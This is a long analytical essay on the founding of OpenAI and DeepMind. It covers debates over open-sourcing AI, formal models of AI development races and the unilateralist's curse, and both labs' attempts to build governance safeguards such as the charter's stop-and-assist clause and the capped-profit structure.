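Alexander then asked what the founders were afraid of. If one company gained power gradually, he expected the government to notice and step in long before the company could rival it. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and then OpenAI's remedy would not work either. This is a good challenge, because the founders had not said how fast they expected AI to improve. But Alexander trusted governments a good deal. A government that depended on one company's AI might find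 it hard to act against that company even if it saw the problem years in advance. He also treated rule by Google as a minor misfortune compared with extinction. People who think a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept more risk to prevent it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had petitioned for openness in AI, disputed the idea that anyone could download a superintelligence. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) argued that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing. If so, a careless person with the plans and an ordinary budget could do little with them. This weakens Alexander's objection, but it also weakens the balance-of-power theory, because if only a few organisations can afford the computers, publishing the plans will not produce many AIs of equal strength. Openness can spread enough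 power to check a giant like Google only if it also gives power to careless people.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to separate the useful kinds of openness from the dangerous ones in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a paper that was circulating by the spring of 2016. In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but warned that sharing source code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrived. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety measures at all. OpenAI could have followed his distinction by publishing its safety work and holding back the rest, but it would then have had less to offer researchers who wanted to publish. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) observed that the question divided people who worked on AI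 safety, and she thought that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

### Sutskever's reply

Alexander's post reached the founders through an acquaintance of Musk's whose name is redacted in the published emails. On 2 January 2016 this person told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

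Sutskever did not dispute the objection that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI, if AI takes off quickly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He answered that OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI came nearer. He took the lab's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

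The reply meets part of the objection. The weak systems of 2016 were not about to take off, so publishing research on them did little immediate harm, and it helped a new lab hire people who might otherwise have worked for Google. But OpenAI would have to recognise when AI was getting close, as DeepMind would under its plan to slow down near the end, and research already published would stay public. In February Sutskever told Musk that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of key ideas and that computing power was less important. If he was right, the published ideas were the most valuable thing a careless competitor could get from OpenAI.

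His reply also gave up much of the balance-of-power theory. Many agents can restrain a bad actor only if they are about as capable as that actor. If OpenAI kept its science private and shared only the benefits, such as medicines or access to a finished product, other people would have no comparable AI to check OpenAI and would have to rely on its board to do so.

The public heard less about this than Musk did. Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and OpenAI released Sutskever's email only in March 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog. The founders did disclose some of their plans, though. The launch text had said "safely", and Brockman told Wired's fact-checker that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. An early version of the company's mission page, preserved by the funder Open Philanthropy, also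 said that OpenAI expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. An attentive reader could therefore have known that the openness was conditional, but not that Sutskever, the research director, justified it for the time being as a way to recruit.

### A counterweight or a careful builder

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew in early 2016. On 19 February he told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and that he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, while approving higher pay for recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was a hostile summary of Hassabis's plan for a single project, but Hassabis had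 not explained who could stop that project if it misused its position.

OpenAI's founders made two arguments. The first was that the world needed a counterweight to Google. A counterweight had to be about as strong as DeepMind and under different control, but not necessarily more careful. The second was that OpenAI would be the more careful builder, with safety as a first-class requirement and no shareholders to please. The journalist Andrew Marantz hears this second argument in Altman's frequent comparisons with the Manhattan Project. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, he says they cast Altman's side as the good guys who must defeat the bad guys.

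Both arguments supported founding a lab in 2015, and they were easy to confuse because both applied to Page. If he controlled the leading lab and did not mind machines replacing people, Google's power was both too concentrated and held by someone careless. The arguments conflict once the new lab succeeds. Suppose OpenAI had gained a two-year lead over DeepMind. A careful builder would keep its methods secret and spend the two years on safety, whereas a counterweight would regard its own lead as the new danger and help others catch up. Altman tried to satisfy both arguments by planning to create the first general AI and then distribute its power, but this delayed the sharing until after OpenAI had won.

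A second lab can limit what Google's owners do with an AI that obeys them. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, a second lab is just another place where somebody might build one, and only greater care can help.

A counterweight can even make the first lab less careful. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that OpenAI's published results would help other competitors who might care less about safety. DeepMind's plan was especially vulnerable to competition, because Hassabis needed a long lead to stop and make his systems safe. OpenAI's founders could reply that DeepMind might never have used its lead that way, because it belonged to Google, and Page now ran Google's parent company, Alphabet. They could add that Facebook was hiring researchers too, so DeepMind's lead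 was never secure.

The two labs competed for staff from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and that its staff were cornering researchers at a conference. The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. A nonprofit founded to make AI about "humanity winning" was therefore in a bidding war within a day, though this doesn't show that either lab cut its safety work.

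The counterweight argument, that nobody should hold AGI alone, also applies to founders who claim to be careful and ask others to trust them with a dangerous technology. Sutskever and Brockman raised this point with Musk in September 2017, during negotiations over OpenAI's future. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they told him that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him create one himself.

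## What race models say about adding a careful team

DeepMind's founders hoped to have no serious rival, but OpenAI became one. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had already studied how an extra competitor affects every team's caution. In October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. The same year, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) explained why well-meaning people who can each act alone tend to act too often. Founders of later AI labs could have read both papers, but it is unclear which of them did.

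### Trading safety for speed

In the race model, each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50%, even though a more capable and more careful team was in the race.

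A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so µ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, a very capable team can beat a reckless one and still be safe. If µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

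Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now bears an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

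s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. With three teams it is 33 per cent, and with five it is 60 per cent. Each extra team reduces the others' chances of winning, so they have less to lose by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2.

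| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity always raises the risk in this model, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

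"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 therefore chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the rival could overtake it by taking even fewer precautions, and would rather do that than lose. Hassabis's plan needed a long lead for much the same reason.

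A later paper, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), revised the result about information. It modelled states competing for a dangerous military technology and found that public information about capabilities is usually less risky than private information, because states may discover that their capabilities are far apart and compete less. States that discover they are close still cut safety drastically. The finding that more teams raise the risk matters more for the founding argument, but it is about adding an ordinary team rather than a careful one.

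### A newcomer unlike the others

The teams in the 2013 model have the same goals and the same enmity, and differ only in their capabilities, which are drawn at random from the same range. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that every firm has an equal chance of winning once capabilities average out. The founders of a safety-minded lab, however, claim that their team is different from the others.

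The model by Armstrong and colleagues allows for one unusually careful team, though they do not solve that case. Suppose two ordinary teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, don't know any team's capability, including their own, and are joined by a third team that always chooses total safety. Before the third team joins, each ordinary team wins half the time and also chooses total safety. The careful team wins about 23 per cent of the time, so each ordinary team's chance of winning falls to about 38 per cent. An ordinary team's best safety level is µ times that chance, or about 0.77, which leaves a 23 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. Since an ordinary team wins 77 per cent of the time, the overall risk rises from zero to about 18 per cent.

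An ordinary third team would have raised the risk to 33 per cent, so the newcomer's caution helps, but not enough to offset the effect of its arrival. Adding a careful team does less harm if the race is already dangerous. With µ = 1, two ordinary teams run a 50 per cent risk on their own. A perfectly careful third team wins only about 4 per cent of the time, and the risk stays at almost exactly 50 per cent.

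Caution helps a leader even less when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader has to discourage the team behind it, so its level of safety depends on that team's enmity. Even a leader that does not care who wins must cut its safety to 0.3 if it is 0.3 ahead of a rival that would hate to lose. But a careful team in second place puts no pressure on the leader to cut safety if it is 0.3 behind and its enmity is 0.3 or less. This result supports Anthropic's idea that a lab can do good from second or third place more than it supports Altman's plan to build the first general AI.

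High enmity is a problem for a lab founded as a counterweight to another. In the model, Musk's dread of a DeepMind victory makes OpenAI the kind of rival that pushes the leading team to cut back on safety.

OpenAI's founders could reply that accidents are the only danger included in the model. If one team builds a working AI and uses it to rule everyone else, the model treats that as a success. The model also assumes that any team willing to work slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, so a team without rivals poses no risk. Someone who thinks no one yet knows how to control a superintelligence would not expect even Hassabis's single project to be safe.

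The trade-off between accidents and concentrated power also exists in ordinary markets. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that a few dominant producers might take better account of safety risks because they would feel less pressure to release products quickly. But concentration could also raise prices, increase inequality and help companies capture their regulators, and a model that covers only accidents cannot show whether accidents or concentrated power is the worse danger.

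### How much harm a careful lab can afford to do

A simple calculation shows when a new lab does more good than harm. Suppose that the risk of disaster without it is r. The new lab would carry a risk of q if it won, and its chance of winning is w. Its arrival also makes everybody hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever wins. The risk after entry is

w(q + d) + (1 − w)(r + d) = r − w(r − q) + d

so entry helps only if d is less than w(r − q).

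As an invented example, let r be 30 per cent, q 10 per cent and w 25 per cent. The new lab's risk is a third of its rivals', but it still does net harm if its arrival adds more than 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. If the founders have overestimated their own caution and q is really 20 per cent, the limit falls to 2.5 points. If their arrival then adds 4 points, they will believe they have lowered the risk from 30 to 29 per cent when they have raised it to 31.5.

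The limit is low because the lab's caution directly reduces the risk only if it wins, while the extra hurry raises the risk whoever wins. A lab that expects to come third has an even lower limit. If its chance of winning is 5 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, it can add only 1 point.

Anthropic's founders would object that this leaves out most of what they hope to achieve. If a lab's research and example lower everyone's risk by g, entry helps whenever d is less than w(r − q) + g. Even a lab with no chance of winning can do good, provided that other labs adopt its methods. The chance of winning, w, mattered most in Altman's 2015 plan, whereas g matters most for Anthropic.

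The founders' own risk, q, may also change during the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development as they competed, and those who fell behind made more unsafe choices. The main findings are exploratory, and the participants were playing a game, whereas executives have colleagues who can object. Still, a lab that starts out careful may become less careful after a rival overtakes it.

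Even a careful newcomer can push the labs it overtakes into taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a leading state and a weaker one. They found that the shared risk can fall if the weaker state is hostile and close behind, and then catches up, presumably because it no longer has to gamble to avoid losing. If AI companies behave similarly, a careful lab that takes the lead might increase the risk.

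### Newer models of the race

Economists have since tried to estimate the effect of an extra lab. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between when AI automates machine learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves everyone less time to learn how to make AI safe.

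In the main version of Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, for two reasons. A lab takes into account only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as the number of labs grows. It also has more rivals to take the prize from. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 75 per cent with three.

Gan then has one of the three labs hold back. If it spends only 0.06 per cent of its computing power on capability research, while racing labs spend 50 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop assumes the third lab already exists. A founder deciding whether to start it should compare 57 per cent with the 53 per cent risk of two labs racing without it. On that comparison, which Gan does not make, even extreme restraint leaves the risk slightly higher than if the lab had never existed.

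A difference of 4 points is too small to mean much, given how Gan arrived at the numbers. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model to fit it. The model also divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so adding a lab automatically reduces the others' shares. The comparison gets worse for a lab that wants to stay near the frontier. At 0.06 per cent, it would need 69 months to make the progress that three racing labs make in 18. If it spends 10 per cent instead, the overall risk is 68 per cent.

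Gan's model gives more encouraging results for safety research that every lab can use. Making such research 25 per cent more productive at every lab would have cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs had kept to their old pace. But the labs sped up because the danger was lower, so the risk fell only to 66 per cent. If a lab's discoveries spread to its rivals, about three-quarters of the benefit would therefore remain after the labs sped up. This supports Anthropic's claim about g, although the model cannot show whether a lab needs to be at the frontier to make those discoveries.

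*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modelling a careful entrant. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes doom more likely if someone reaches AGI. But the paper also finds that "cautious public entry" can make people better off in some environments. A public project presumably has no investors to repay, so this finding supports a careful government lab more than a careful start-up.

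These models show that a careful newcomer can help under some conditions, but none supports assuming that it will. Most describe how a given set of competitors behaves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models two firms that can each choose to pause. The founders therefore still have to estimate d, w, q and g themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who independently estimate whether a project is worth doing will sometimes disagree, even if they all want what is best for the world. If any of them can start it alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, so people start too many harmful projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, the published version of the 2013 paper) compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

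Suppose that founding another AI lab would be harmful, and that five groups could do it. None is greedy or biased, but each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all five stay out is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one enters. With ten groups, that chance rises to 89 per cent.

The fact that someone has founded a lab is therefore weak evidence that founding it was wise. If each of the five groups had an independent 80 per cent chance of judging correctly whether entry was good, the chance that at least one entered would be nearly 100 per cent when entry was good and 67 per cent when it was bad. An observer who started with even odds and then saw a lab founded should end up only about 60 per cent confident that entry was good.

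Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, reasoning that was close to Altman's in 2015. By Bostrom and his co-authors' account, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

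"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people who can act alone make themselves less likely to do so. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. OpenAI's founders apparently did little of this with DeepMind before launching OpenAI.

People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. Each person assumes that they are the most optimistic of the group, re-estimates the project's value on that assumption, and acts only if it still seems worthwhile. In the paper's example, the possible values of the project and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should then act only if their initial estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. Someone thinking of founding a lab would therefore need a stronger case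 if many others had considered it and declined.

The paper's other suggestion is that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research.

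AI companies would find such an agreement harder because they are competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that even the possibility of antitrust action might deter them from cooperating on safety. Another problem is that a vote among existing AI labs would exclude every researcher who had refused to found one because they thought it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project because they decided against it long ago and never developed the means.

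The strongest criticisms of the paper, including *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, build on a concession in it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that the principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars of the past were too deferential, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original. Founders of AI companies, who can become rich if they succeed, are probably even less deferential.

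The curse does not fit AI labs exactly. The model assumes that people judge independently, but many founders read the same writers and knew each other. If all five groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful entry would fall from 67 to 20 per cent, but they could not discover a mistake by comparing their judgments. The model also leaves out self-interest, which would make harmful entry more likely.

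The most important difference is that the project in the model has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas founders of a safety-minded lab think their own lab would be good even if an ordinary one would be bad. But the curse also affects that judgment, because the groups that most overestimate their own caution are among the most likely to go ahead with founding a lab. For example, founders who put their own risk at 10 per cent when it is really 20 are more likely to enter than equally careful people who estimate it correctly.

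## How DeepMind and OpenAI tried to secure their safeguards, 2015–2021

Founders who worry that pressure will make them less careful can try to set limits on themselves in advance. Between 2015 and 2021, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI each tried to set up a board that could overrule the lab's funders. Both labs needed more money every year to stay near the frontier, and funders wanted something in return.

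### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders won an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but Google owned and funded DeepMind. The founders began negotiating for more independence around the time Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. The effort, which Mallaby recounts in his biography of Hassabis, was code-named Project Mario.

The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each side voted together, either would need two of the independents for a majority, so Alphabet would no longer be able to overrule the founders by itself. That was an improvement on the 2014 board, whose membership was secret. But a lot would depend on who chose the independents, and even a board that could block Alphabet's decisions might be unable to make Alphabet pay for DeepMind's next computer.

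By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. He was publicly saying that year that Google was becoming an "AI first" company, so he had an obvious reason to keep its best-known AI lab. DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion and leave, and Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it, even though he had helped start OpenAI.

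It is doubtful whether $5 billion would have been enough. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind might be spending about $500 million a year, apparently excluding computing. At that rate the money would have lasted ten years. But by the end of 2018 Musk thought that competing with Google took "billions per year", which would have used it up in two or three. DeepMind also relied on Google's hardware. Sutskever believed it had rented 5,000 graphics chips from another Google team for AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. These are competitors' guesses, from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but they suggest why DeepMind would have found it hard to carry out a threat to leave Google.

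The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", a name that suggests a duty to the world as well as to an owner. Terms discussed in 2018 included $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, which is three times Karpathy's estimate of DeepMind's spending. Such a deal would have solved the founders' problem, but Alphabet would have been paying for a lab it no longer controlled. The talks ended in 2021 without a deal, and Google kept control.

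According to Mallaby, Hassabis concluded that formal structures mattered less than he had thought, and that he could do more for safety by influencing Google's decisions from inside. Years of bargaining had failed to produce a board that could overrule DeepMind's owner, which partly supports his view. But his influence would last only as long as Google's leaders chose to listen, and he had originally wanted a "trustless" arrangement because goodwill can run out. The board of nine would also have limited Hassabis's own power.

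### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI started with what DeepMind's founders were asking for, a board with no owner above it, but it was short of money. This became a pressing problem when Sutskever, who in early 2016 had thought ideas were scarcer than computing power, changed his mind. In June 2017 he explained that a large computer cluster used to let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, making it 100 times larger without taking longer. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

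A month later he wrote that neural networks, the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, had been right and had only lacked modern hardware. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

Donors could probably have paid for the 5,000 chips. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Both figures were far below $10 billion, but Brockman wrote in his private journal that November that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster. The founders expected the shortage to come later, so they had some time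 to decide what to do about it.

The journal came out in Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts to supply context. In them, Brockman records Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash. The nonprofit had no owner, but it depended on Musk, and a donor that large has as much leverage as a shareholder. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld his funding in the middle of negotiations over the lab's future, and Hoffman covered salaries.

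### The emails of September 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders broadly agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board that would grow to about 16 people, of whom he would appoint four. He described this as 25 per cent of the influence and the least he was comfortable with. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, for the venture.

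Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September, they warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", which they also sent to Altman. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation they had seen that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared he would change his mind as the company approached AGI. Musk had apparently told them they could always leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual, so their leaving would not stop him.

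Their reasoning applies to every founder who asks for power now and promises to give it up later. The founder must keep that promise when the power is most valuable, and by then nobody may be able to enforce it. Altman's 2015 plan had the same weakness.

Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives and their own. They did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk over control.

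Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman testified that when the founders discussed who would succeed Musk, Musk suggested he might pass control to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The remark fits Sutskever's fear well, though Altman was defending himself in the case when he recalled it. The trial did not settle who had behaved properly in 2017, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI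 in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Tesla and Musk's exit

After the negotiations broke down, Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately and much more later. Karpathy argued for the merger in January 2018. He thought OpenAI was burning cash and, as a nonprofit, could never match Google. A new for-profit company would have to build a product, which would distract from research, and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Tesla already had a business, and he thought that if OpenAI helped it build self-driving cars, sales could pay for AI research on Google's scale.

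Karpathy also argued that a lab too poor to compete might make matters worse by publishing its research, because Google could copy every advance and apply it with far more computing power. This was an uncomfortable point for people who had founded OpenAI to restrain Google. Musk agreed with him that Tesla was the only path to becoming a counterweight to Google, but thought that even with Tesla the chance was small, though not zero.

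Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to involving Tesla because it had a duty to make money for its shareholders. In November Brockman listed their preferred options, starting with a for-profit company with an appropriate control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, and finally "us quitting and doing our own thing". They also considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk rejected the idea as a threat to OpenAI's credibility.

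Musk told OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018 that he was leaving and would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he told Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%."

In the journal entry most damaging to OpenAI, Brockman wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it to a for-profit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sixteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk. OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's terms and then break them, and that he and Sutskever decided not to accept. Musk had also left before OpenAI created the for-profit arm. He saw the announcement before it was published and asked only that it state he had no financial interest. These are good answers to the charge that OpenAI deceived Musk, but whether the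 new structure protected the mission depends on its terms.

### The stop-and-assist clause

In April 2018, less than two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project that was close to AGI and start helping it. Brockman had expressed a similar idea in January, when he told Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

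In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team can be careful if the team behind it does not mind losing. With its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to be that kind of follower. The exact wording matters because the leader has to believe the promise before it slows down.

OpenAI's charter expressed concern that "late-stage AGI development" could become a race without time for adequate precautions. Its promise to stop competing applied only once another project was close to building AGI, so it did nothing to slow competition before then. Until that point OpenAI would compete as hard as anyone. The charter said it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

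The promise covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI did not say whose values it meant or how much caution was enough, and it named no outside judge, so it would presumably have decided for itself which projects qualified. The most likely candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, but seven months before the promise, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They could easily have concluded that DeepMind did not qualify. The promise also excluded any project that OpenAI considered careless, however close it was to building AGI.

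The other project also had to come close to AGI "before we do". A competitor two years ahead would clearly be first, but if two labs are only weeks apart, each can claim to be in front. Labs also have the strongest reason to cut safety work when they are that close.

OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not define success, though presumably it meant building AGI. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances without seeing its unpublished work. If OpenAI put them at 40 per cent and the competitor's own staff put them at 60, OpenAI would not consider the condition met. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years.

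The words "typical" and "might" left room for a different trigger, and OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". The leading lab would have to agree, and it might not want help from a competitor that would learn its methods. OpenAI also didn't specify what helping would involve. It could mean sending safety researchers, closing its own AGI project or handing over its computers, which might even bring AGI sooner.

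Still, the clause required more of OpenAI than the other early safeguards did. DeepMind's agreement with Google restricted what Google could do with AGI, while OpenAI offered to give up being first to build it. OpenAI also published its promise, so employees and the public could cite it.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times.

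TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Until then, the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake. If the stake earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the $4 billion above the cap. OpenAI expected that if it built AGI, it would create far more value than it would owe investors, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

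The cap was also supposed to make OpenAI safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company did not want an incentive to capture unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But the cap changes an investor's incentives only when returns approach it. If a hurried release would raise the return from 20 times the investment to 60, an investor capped at 100 times would gain as much from it as an investor with no cap.

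The rules about control mattered more for safety. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those with stakes could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. All investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost money. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. This gave the stop-and-assist promise some legal support, because investors could not easily claim they had not been warned. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

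OpenAI kept the right to change these arrangements, and Fortune (2025) reported a restructuring plan that would remove the cap but keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI had been more candid about the danger in a draft that Altman sent to Musk five days before the launch. It wrote that it had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but feared that this "would mean giving up our mission". The published version said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

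The draft had also mentioned licensing technology before AGI to earn money, as long as this did not distract from research. OpenAI removed that remark too, but four months later it agreed to such licensing with Microsoft. Microsoft (2019) announced on 22 July that it would invest $1 billion and become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Brockman explained in OpenAI (2019) that selling a product would have changed the lab's focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

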